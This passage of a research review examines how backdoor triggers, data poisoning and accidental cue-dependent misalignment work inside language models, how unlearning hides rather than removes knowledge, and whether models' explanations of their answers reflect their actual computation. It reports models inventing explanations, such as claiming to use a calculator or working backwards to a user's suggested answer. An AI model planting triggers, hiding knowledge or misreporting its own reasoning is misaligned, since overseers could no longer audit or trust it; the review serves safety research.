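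- For the language heads, they used no triggers. They ran the model on an English passage and replaced each head's output with its average output on passages in the other language.

They then compared the top ten heads on each list. The overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes, meaning the lists shared three to six heads. Two random lists would have an overlap below 0.01.

Random lists are a lenient comparison, and given Li and Subramani's objection to shared parts, a list of heads for an unrelated task would be a better control. The shared heads' outputs are more informative. Lasnier and colleagues took the head with the strongest overlap and compared its average output after the trigger and in ordinary text. The cosine similarity was 0.13 to 0.80 within a language and closer to zero between French and German. So the head seems to add something specific to the language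 both after the trigger and in ordinary text, although the similarity is slight at the low end of that range.

Removing the shared heads damaged the models' predictions of German text more than removing random heads did, whether the text followed the trigger or ordinary German. Removing them had no significant effect on French predictions in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that Gaperon defaults to French because its training data contained so much of it. Other heads may also have compensated for the missing ones. The German result is evidence that the trigger depends on shared heads. For French in the larger models, the evidence shows only that some of the same heads can influence predictions after both the trigger and ordinary French.

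### Following the trigger through the network

In the same models, trigger information forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced how the 8-billion-parameter model processes the French trigger in those layers and later ones. They replaced the trigger's nine tokens with noise, restored one internal state at a time from a normal run, and measured how much of the model's preference for French words over English ones came back.

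The model detects the cue mainly in layers 3 to 7 of 32, where attention heads gather information from the cue's nine tokens into the last one. Detection is distributed across many heads, even though the cue is a single fixed phrase. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20–25%.

The detector also tolerates most changes in word order. When the researchers reordered the three words but kept each one intact, the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time, except that complete reversal lowered its success to 70%. When they shuffled all nine tokens, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger. The heads seem to recognise each word separately and then add up the results.

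From layer 8 onwards, the signal sits at the last token of the trigger. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the model's state at this position in any of these layers with the state from a run without the trigger, the preference for French almost disappeared. This has to happen in the last layer, because the model predicts the next token from that state alone. The result is more informative in the middle layers, where later heads could still have read the same information from the other trigger tokens but apparently did not. However, the method replaces the whole state at that position, so it doesn't show that a small part of the state holds the signal. The replacement also sometimes made the model write nonsense.

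Kulumba and colleagues trained probes on French and English sentences, and the probes detected ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probes missed the signal through most of the middle and later layers. They classified the text as English until the output, where their estimate rose to nearly 100% French. The researchers conclude that the signal travels at right angles to the model's usual direction for French.

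The evidence for that geometry is weaker than the evidence that the probes fail. As they acknowledge, the direction for French is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so there is no stable direction for the signal to be at right angles to. The probes were also trained on sentences where the text so far and the next word are in the same language, whereas on a triggered prompt the text so far is English and the next word will be French. A probe that outputs "English" may therefore be correctly identifying the language of the prompt. An English request for a French translation would be a useful control, because there too the model is about to write French after English text.

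The last stage is more concentrated. The MLP block in the final layer accounts for about 62% of the effect, and attention in layer 17 for another 22%. The layer 17 figure varies widely between prompts, and the researchers could not establish what that layer does.

### Features that detect and features that control

A whole MLP block or a whole state is too coarse to remove safely, so Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller parts in *LLM Forensics*. They compared triggered prompts with ordinary documents and with English requests for a translation, to rule out features that respond to any request for French. They scored each feature with F1, which is 1 when the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the others. To test separately whether features control the behaviour, they ablated features on triggered prompts and added single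 features to ordinary English prompts.

Features that detected a trigger well were often useless for controlling the model's output. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature from the attention-output autoencoder detected the French trigger with a perfect F1 score, but adding it produced French on only 1% of prompts, and ablating the features selected from the same autoencoder had no effect. Residual-stream features at the same layer worked for both detection and control. Ablating a set of them cut French continuations from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the time.

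The results for German were different. Ablating residual-stream features in that layer reduced German continuations from 92% to zero, but in tests across all layers, adding a trigger feature never produced German on more than 1% of ordinary prompts. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of German in the training data, where it made up under 1%. But when they trained an autoencoder on text without triggers, they found a feature that produced German on 93% of ordinary English prompts. A single direction can evidently push the model into German. The features that detect the German trigger may be necessary for the switch but not sufficient to cause it.

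Late features can also mislead. In the final layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts but also on many others, and ablating the selected features did not reduce French output at all. The output language is already determined by that point, so the feature only reflects it.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues found a similar gap between detection and control in 16 other backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They steered along a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used in a probe to detect sleeper agents. This switched off backdoors no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but somebody checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger.

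Antoun and colleagues also tested whether the same features detect the French and German triggers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, at least one feature had an F1 of 0.8 or more for both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare. In the 1-billion-parameter model, no feature did in any of 10 layers. The larger model seems to have a partly shared detector for the two phrases. However, this is only one pair of models, and enriching the autoencoders' training data with triggered text may have encouraged a feature that responds to either phrase.

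### Shared heads and a hidden signal

The results seem to conflict, because the trigger works through ordinary language heads but its signal is invisible to ordinary language probes. Both can be true, because a single part can read several directions and write the same thing in response to each. Suppose a late head computes

output = (*v*₁ · *x* + *v*₂ · *x*) *u*

where *u* pushes the model towards French. Ordinary French text gives *x* a component of 1 along *v*₁ and 0 along *v*₂. The trigger does the opposite. The head's output is *u* in both cases, so patching identifies it as a trigger head and as a language head. A probe trained on French text learns to read *v*₁ and finds nothing on a triggered prompt. The signal is separate while it travels and shared once the head has acted.

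The stages also occur at different depths. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads most clearly shared by ordinary French and its trigger are in layers 27 and 30, after most of the layers where the probes fail.

| Stage | Parts in the 8-billion-parameter model | Dedicated or shared? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the phrase | Many heads in layers 3–7 | Responds to the right tokens in each word, but the heads may have other jobs |
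| Carrying the signal | The last trigger token, from about layer 8 | Missed by French probes; some features also respond to the German trigger |
| Producing French | The final MLP block and some late heads | The heads also serve ordinary French; the MLP block acts on every token |

One remaining disagreement is over how much the late heads that Lasnier and colleagues identified contribute to the French trigger's effect. If the final MLP block and layer 17 supply about 84% of the effect, these heads can supply only a small part, which would explain why removing them hardly affected French. The trigger and ordinary French would then share mostly the final MLP block, though they could use different neurons within it. Kulumba and colleagues think the block treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike, but establishing this would require comparing its neurons on the two kinds of prompt.

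Ablating the trigger features stops the model from producing French after the trigger. The ablations don't show that ordinary French and translation survive, so they don't show that the carrying stage is a module either.

### What finetuning reuses

Gaperon learned its triggers during pretraining, but many planted behaviours come from finetuning, which continues training a finished model on a small set of examples. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in finetuned models with the same neuron in the base version. Their models included some with backdoors and some that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task. They conclude that finetuning reuses functions the neurons already had from pretraining, and that the changed neurons help an auditor find the hidden behaviour. This fits the last stage in Gaperon, where a new cue activates existing mechanisms for French. It also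 means that a neuron involved in a planted behaviour probably has an older function, and that removing the neuron would damage that function.

Shone and Dunlap also examined unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They tested public models whose developers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge instead. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese report on the work, gives the main figures. On a standard multiple-choice test, some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, no better than guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

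The knowledge was hidden in two ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts like a trigger and disrupts the model's internal computation. In others, the right answer seems to form partway through the network, and later layers suppress it. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked the first way. In a few models, restoring several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state was enough to make some right answers rank first again.

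In the formula for defaults and overrides, the right answer is still the default, and the subject of the question triggers the override. The developers trained the model to fail on one subject and work normally on the rest. This created a trigger they hadn't intended, because a mechanism that recognises the subject and disrupts the answer meets both requirements without erasing any knowledge. The first test alone may overstate how much knowledge is left, since ranking the right answer above three others is easier than producing it unprompted. But other work also suggests that knowledge remains. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests.

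### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Ordinary finetuning can also create a trigger by accident. Earlier work found that a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user may also give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Mixing in harmless data seems to prevent it, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the misbehaviour often returns when a prompt resembles the bad training examples.

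In one experiment, they finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. When a user said they were bored on a road trip, the model never gave a misaligned answer. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, it did so 8.7% of the time. In another, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked general questions, with or without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string:

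| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o with the instruction | GPT-4.1 with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the instruction, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have found almost no misalignment. Training GPT-4o on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code reduced misalignment much more than mixing the two. The rate with the instruction fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

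The cue can work through its wording rather than its meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The instruction was meant to explain the odd answers so that the model would not adopt the character in general. This mostly worked, but with the instruction present the models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also made them adopt the character at a substantial rate. The results differed greatly between training runs on the same data. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in up to 90% of answers. A recogniser found in one of these models might therefore not exist in another.

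Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, offer an explanation of how harmless data can attach a trait to a cue. They finetuned an open model on examples of cheating on programming tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. When tested with that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, about the same as before finetuning. When clean examples with an ordinary instruction made up 80% of the training data, that rate rose to 16%. The rate when tested with an ordinary instruction did not change.

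Their explanation is a simple regression:

*trait* = *a* × *task* + *b* × *trigger*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in every bad example the task feature has a strength of 3, the trigger has a strength of 1, and the trait is 1. Any weights *a* on the task and *b* on the trigger fit the data if 3*a* + *b* = 1. Training that penalises large weights settles on *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, so the task contributes 0.9 of the predicted trait. If the trigger appears with a different task, the predicted trait is only 0.1. Adding clean examples, in which the task is present but the trigger and the trait are absent, forces *a* to 0 and therefore *b* to 1, so the trigger alone now predicts the full trait.

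The bad examples are the same in both cases, but the contrast with clean data turns the instruction into a trigger. Real training data offers many such contrasts because it mixes sources with their own formats and instructions. The model that learned to exploit reward-model biases in chats but not in plain text may be an example. Clarke and colleagues demonstrated the effect only in small models, with datasets they built for the purpose.

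### Planted and ordinary triggers

These experiments make it likely that ordinary training can produce conditional behaviour that outwardly resembles a backdoor. But they measure only what the models write, so they do not show whether the models' internal mechanisms resemble Gaperon's.

Accidental and planted triggers probably differ at the first stage, because a meaningless Latin phrase needs a new detector, whereas a model already has features for fish and Python before finetuning. An accidental trigger could therefore use existing parts and need only a new connection between them. The effect in Gaperon is also unusually easy to produce, because the model already knows how to write French, and Armstrong and colleagues found that languages are far easier to separate from one another than school subjects are. A broad change in character may have no comparable machinery in the last layers.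 The proposed gates in refusal had little influence on whether a model refused, which is a reason not to assume that other overrides pass through a similar bottleneck.

A trigger planted by *narrow finetuning*, which trains a model on one subject, may be much easier to detect than one that arose in ordinary training. Narrow finetuning changes the model's activations even on unrelated text. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), the changes on the first few tokens of random text are enough to reveal what the training was about.

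In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They used seven methods to train 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. Within each habit, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They then looked for the habit on unrelated prompts using activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations.

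The oracles' success varied greatly between models that behaved almost identically. The habits were often harder to find when the researchers built them into the model's normal post-training than when they added them afterwards. They were harder still to find in models that had learned them from another model's answers. The oracles succeeded 16.3% of the time on those models and 41.1% of the time on models trained directly. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect on the oracles' success, though it might seem to make planted behaviours more realistic.

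A habit that is hard to read may still use a small circuit, since a trigger-specific circuit should be inactive on unrelated prompts. But the results do mean that a clear finding in one planted model is weak evidence about a naturally trained one, even when both respond to the same cue. This problem affects Gaperon less than most because its two triggers were part of pretraining, but they are still fixed phrases with the same kind of effect. Dubiński and colleagues also produced cue-dependent misalignment in Qwen3-32B, whose weights are public, so researchers could trace an accidental trigger through the same three stages.

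## Explaining an answer and producing it

If a model could report which cue triggered its behaviour, researchers could ask it instead of tracing the trigger through the network. How far they should trust the report depends on how the model produces it. When a model explains its answer, it may reuse the computation that produced the answer, or it may make up a plausible explanation from the question and answer alone.

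### Why transcripts cannot settle it

Suppose the user who pasted in the novel gets the answer "Sydney" and asks why. The model would have answered "Canberra" without the novel, but it replies that Sydney is the seat of Australia's government and doesn't mention the novel. A reader can't tell from the transcript whether the computation behind this explanation used the novel.

A reply that did mention the novel would not settle the question either. The novel is still in the prompt, so the model could guess that it mattered, as could anyone else who read the conversation.

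A model can reuse the computation behind an answer by retrieving internal states from earlier tokens or by running the same mechanisms again on the same question. Only retrieval would give it a record of the original computation.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear mismatch between method and explanation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, the attribution graph shows two main pathways working in parallel:

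- One estimates the size of the answer. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrives at a sum near 92.
- The other finds the last digit. It recognises that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and looks up the memorised fact that such a sum ends in 5.

The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got this answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph contains no carrying step. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, and found the same features as when they gave the model only the sum.

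Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the school method, but it learned to add by a separate process that nobody had to describe.

The model also uses its addition features outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995, which is the volume number added to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing the feature with one for adding two 9s changed the prediction to 1998.

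The example shows that the model's explanation of its method is wrong, but not that the model computes the answer and the explanation separately. The researchers traced how the model produced "95", not how it produced the explanation. The model may well use the same memorised fact again when it writes that 6 + 9 = 15, so the explanation could reuse part of the circuit that produced the answer and still misdescribe the method as a whole.

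### Working that matches and working that does not

Models also write out their working before they answer, and Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases. In one, Claude needed the square root of 0.64 as a step in a problem. It found the square root of 64, and its written working matched the attribution graph.

When asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph shows no sign of a calculation. The model seems to have guessed, although a calculation could be missing from the graph.

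In the third case, the user asked for the same cosine but said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and reported a cosine of 0.8. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the model's working led to those answers instead. In the square-root problem, the model found 8 whatever answer they suggested.

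The graph doesn't show why the model relied on the user's answer, because the method takes attention patterns as given. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor often wouldn't have.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes probes that can predict a model's final answer before the model has written any reasoning. Steering the model's activations along a probe's direction changed the answer, and the model then wrote reasoning to match. Some of this reasoning relied on false premises, some reached a conclusion that did not follow, and a considerable share did both.

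This looks like reasoning invented to fit a decision already made. However, the paper argues that the direction represents concepts relevant to the task, not a stored answer. If so, steering may have changed what the model was reasoning from as well as its conclusion. Reasoning written before an answer can also help produce it, so these cases are only indirect evidence about explanations that a user asks for afterwards.

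### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compared the causes of an answer with the causes of an explanation written after it. They changed a few words in a question so that its correct answer changed. They then patched in the original states, one token and layer at a time, and measured how much of the original answer's probability came back. This gave a map of where the answer came from. They made a second map for the explanation and measured how similar the two were:

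*faithfulness* = cosine similarity between the answer's map and the explanation's map

On commonsense questions, the score rose from 0.13 in the base version of Gemma 2 2B to 0.25 in the chat version, and from 0.18 to 0.39 in Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 2 27B it rose only from 0.34 to 0.37. Chat training therefore seems to bring explanations closer to the computation behind the answer.

But two maps can be similar simply because the changed words are usually the most important ones in the question, so they would probably affect anything the model wrote about it. A map for some other output, such as a summary of the question, would show how much similarity to expect from this alone.

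### A cue that explanations leave out

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) set out controls for this kind of problem. The experiments used 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a claim that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Without the claim, models chose that option about 22% of the time. Adding it raised the rate by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 64 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65 in Qwen3-8B.

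In the next turn, the model was asked why it had chosen the option. In three of the four models tested, all except Llama-3.2-1B, at most 1.8% of the explanations credited the expert. Qwen3-8B mentioned the cue in 6.4% of its explanations, and did so more often when it had resisted the cue (16.7%) than when it had followed it (3.1%).

To find out whether the cue affected the explanation internally, Eftekharizadeh compared prompts in which the expert named different wrong options. The answer to be explained stayed the same, so any effect had to be on the explanation. Each of three common kinds of evidence needs its own control:

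| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Other possible cause | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect | They matter for writing any text | Random components of the same type in the same layers | The chosen components had 1.85 times the effect; the standard required 2 |
| Copying states from the answering run changes the explanation | Any foreign state would change it | States from a run in which the expert named another option | Effects of 0.194 and 0.189 |
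| Editing a direction that encodes the cue changes the explanation | The edit disturbs the model in some other way | A direction fitted to scrambled cue labels | In the strongest case, the scrambled direction had 61–76% of the effect |

The copying result shows most clearly why controls matter. Copying the states had an effect of 0.194, but states carrying a different cue had almost the same effect. Nearly all of the effect was therefore a general response to foreign states in the network, so it is little evidence that the states carried the cue into the explanation.

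The test of directions was the main one of the three and the only one run on the final test data. The directions captured 94–97% of the variation between prompts with different cues. Eftekharizadeh edited the model's state along these directions at the last token of the answer prompt, then measured the change in the first word of the explanation. A score of 1 means the edit had as much effect as changing the cue in the prompt.

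The strongest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, where removing the direction scored 0.0028. This was reliably more than removing a random direction drawn to resemble the model's activations. But a random direction doesn't control for the fitting procedure, so Eftekharizadeh also shuffled the record of which option each expert had named and fitted a new direction to the shuffled labels. This direction had no real connection to the cue, but it reproduced 61–76% of the effect. The standard required

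|effect of scrambled direction| / |effect of cue direction| < 0.5

with the whole confidence interval below that limit. At 70%, about 0.0020 of the 0.0028 would have nothing to do with which option the expert named.

Even the full effect was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself. In Qwen3-8B the largest reliable effect was about 0.01%, and in Qwen3-1.7B there was none. The edit may have missed a larger effect because of where it was made. It changed one token's state in one layer, and that layer was very early in at least two of the models. The sentence about the expert was still in the prompt, so later attention heads could read the cue from there.

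### A partial pass and a limited failure

Llama-3.2-1B met the standard on one of its two tests. Replacing its state along the cue direction with the value from the other cue scored 0.00047, reliably more than either control. But the larger effect could be due to larger edits, which were about 3 times the size of those along the scrambled direction and 12 times the size of those along the random one. Edits can differ in size even when the directions have equal length, because the model's state may extend further along one direction than another.

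Results from the same model also show why final tests need fresh data. Removing the model's cue direction had a small but reliable effect on the data used to settle the design, but the effect was not distinguishable from zero on the test data.

Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a failed test leaves the link "not established". It does not show that the explanation does not depend on the cue, because the model could use the cue through another direction, a nonlinear code, or a combination of states at several tokens. These edits would not detect any of those.

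Two features of the design also limit what a positive result can show. Changing the option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, so an effect could come from either change. When a model had not followed the cue, it was prompted to justify an answer it had not given.

### Training a model to explain itself

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes that a self-report counts as introspective if it shares computational structure with the decision it describes. This criterion doesn't require judging the report's content. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) looked for this shared structure in a model they had trained to explain itself.

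They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and recorded how its answers changed when they removed the hint. They then trained it to predict these changes. Training on explanations can also alter how a model answers, so they added a penalty for this, called behavioural regularisation:

*loss* = error in explanations + *λ* × change in the model's answers

The penalty reduced but did not eliminate the change in the model's answers, so some of the recorded explanations became out of date. The model had been trained to describe its old behaviour, but its explanations matched that behaviour only 78.5% of the time and its new behaviour about 88% of the time. Where the two behaviours conflicted, the explanation matched the new one in 79% of cases. Without the penalty, explanations matched the old behaviour better. Before any training, the model's explanations were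 right only 14–18% of the time across three tasks.

The new behaviour might have been easier to predict. To check, the researchers trained another copy of the original Qwen on the first model's new behaviour. This copy predicted the first model's behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, well below the first model's 88% when predicting its own.

The explanations were also accurate for behaviour the model had not been trained to explain. Guo and colleagues trained a version of the model to give particular answers to nonsense questions, but trained it to explain only its answers to ordinary ones. In 90.5% of cases, it correctly predicted how removing a hint would change its answers to the nonsense questions. A model given explanation training but not trained on the nonsense questions predicted those answers only at chance.

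To look for shared computation, the researchers paired questions that had the same hint but differed in whether removing it would change the answer. They copied the state at one token and layer from one question to the other, once when the model had to answer and once when it had to explain. They measured both effects on the same scale:

*effect* = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Each term is a difference in logits, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the patch fully reproduced the output for the source question. Across tokens and layers, the effects on answers and explanations had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.527 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model. Places that affected the answer therefore also tended to affect the explanation, much more so after training with the penalty.

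### Applying the controls

Guo and colleagues did not set out to meet Eftekharizadeh's standard, but its controls show what the correlation leaves open.

Some places in a prompt matter for almost any output, which could produce a correlation without any specific link. The original model is a weak control for this because it could barely do the explanation task. The model trained without the penalty is a better control because it had learned to explain the old behaviour to some extent, and its correlation was still much lower. The general importance of these places is therefore unlikely to explain all of the 0.89 correlation, although it may explain part of it.

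A patch could also disrupt the model without carrying any information. Suppose the logit difference is 3 for the source question and −3 for the target. A patch that only erased the model's preference would bring the difference to 0, which gives an effect of 0.5. The largest effects on answers were about 0.4, so disruption could produce effects of this size. A suitable control would copy states from a different question on which the model behaves the same way as on the target. If these states changed the explanation just as much, the original patches would not be carrying the decision.

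The size of the edits could also contribute to the correlation. A patch makes a larger change when the two questions' states differ more, and a larger change could move both outputs further. Comparing edit sizes across the three versions of the model would show whether this contributes.

The strictest test would be a scrambled version of the training. Guo and colleagues came close to this in a separate experiment, where they made a set share of the explanation labels wrong. The coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels matched the model's current behaviour, but at 60% or below the explanations stopped being accurate at all. Patching one of those failed models would show how much correlation the training procedure produces when it doesn't teach the model to explain itself.

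As a check, the researchers also measured the model's answer without the hint. Patches then moved the answer and the explanation together when copied in one direction but not in the other. The researchers cannot explain the difference.

The experiment also tests a different kind of reuse from Eftekharizadeh's. Guo and colleagues give the model a prompt that contains the question and the hint, but no earlier answer of its own, and the model predicts how its answer would change. It can do this by running its question-answering machinery, so the correlation is evidence of shared machinery rather than of retrieval from an earlier answer. Whole states can also hold separate information for the answer and the explanation, so a finer test is needed to establish that the machinery is shared.

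### Does a model have privileged access to itself?

If explanations draw on a model's own computation, the model should be better at explaining itself than an outsider with the same training data. *Looking Inward* (2024) introduced this kind of test for predictions about behaviour. It reports evidence that models can introspect on simple tasks, but not on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story.

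Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, extended the test to what happens inside a model. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how Qwen's answers would change if researchers removed a hint or patched an internal state. The table shows how often each prediction was exactly right:

| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Patching a state |
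|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Qwen has a clear advantage in explaining itself, but only after training. Before training, it predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, but its answer changed for about two thirds of the test questions.

The patching result depends less on reading internal states than it seems to. In that task, the researchers gave the explainer the state they were going to insert. When they trained Qwen without it, accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still above Llama's score. Qwen therefore achieved most of its success from the text of the question and the description of the patch, without inspecting the inserted state. Running its own computations on that text may have helped.

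Closely related models also have this advantage. When describing features inside Llama-3.1-8B, the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100, Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, and Qwen scored 70.3. Models whose activations were more similar to the target model's gave better explanations. A model's "privileged" access to its own features may therefore come from similarity, since a copy of the model is the most similar explainer.

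Other tests have found that models have no advantage in predicting themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to real users' prompts would alter a model's behaviour. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a similar finding about sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Models guessed their own temperature no better than they guessed other models'.

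Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that some apparent successes at introspection don't require access to internal states. In one earlier experiment, models had to report how far they relied on their memory rather than a false statement in the prompt, and their answers were checked against labels calculated from their activations. Llama 3 70B chose the right one of three labels 46% or 54% of the time, depending on the measure used to calculate them. A simple classifier that predicted the labels from only two words in each example, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 49–57% of the time.

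Singh and colleagues also tested whether models can tell that someone has altered their activations. Such an alteration is not visible in the text, so detecting it requires internal access. But when an unusual prompt was used to push four open models towards a concept, the models often reported an alteration that had not happened. They seem to have detected that something was odd.

Singh and colleagues want evidence of privileged access and of a second computation that represents the first. This is a stricter requirement than reuse. A model can predict its own answer by solving the question again, which reuses its machinery without needing to represent how that machinery works. Claude could likewise rerun its addition pathways perfectly and still wrongly report that it carried the 1.

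### Whether the separation is fixed

A transformer's design doesn't require explaining an answer to be separate from producing it. The strongest evidence is that training made Qwen3-8B's explanations far more accurate and tied them more closely to the states that affect its answers, while its architecture stayed the same. How separate explaining and answering are therefore depends at least partly on training.

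Ordinary training does little to connect a model's explanation of an answer to the process that produced it. It teaches the model to write explanations like those people write, and an account of carrying the 1 resembles those more than an accurate account of two parallel pathways does. When Guo and colleagues rewarded explanations for matching what the model had done, the connection became stronger. The reward did not account for the whole increase, because the same explanation labels produced a weaker connection without the penalty on changes in behaviour.

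The conditions for this coupling are still unclear. Guo and colleagues suspected that the labels have to stay close to the model's current behaviour during training, but higher learning rates moved the model further from its original behaviour and made the coupling stronger. A form of training that uses less compute and restricts changes to the weights produced no coupling unless the restriction was fairly loose. Each model also learned to explain only one kind of cue, in fixed wording.

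Shared machinery fits the results on this narrow task better than a separate explainer that works only from the text. For ordinary models asked "why did you say that?", neither account has been established. A direct test would train a model as Guo and colleagues did, let it answer under the influence of the expert's opinion, and ask it why. If states from the answering run moved its explanation towards the option the expert had named, but states carrying another cue or a scrambled direction did not, the model would be using a record of its own decision.
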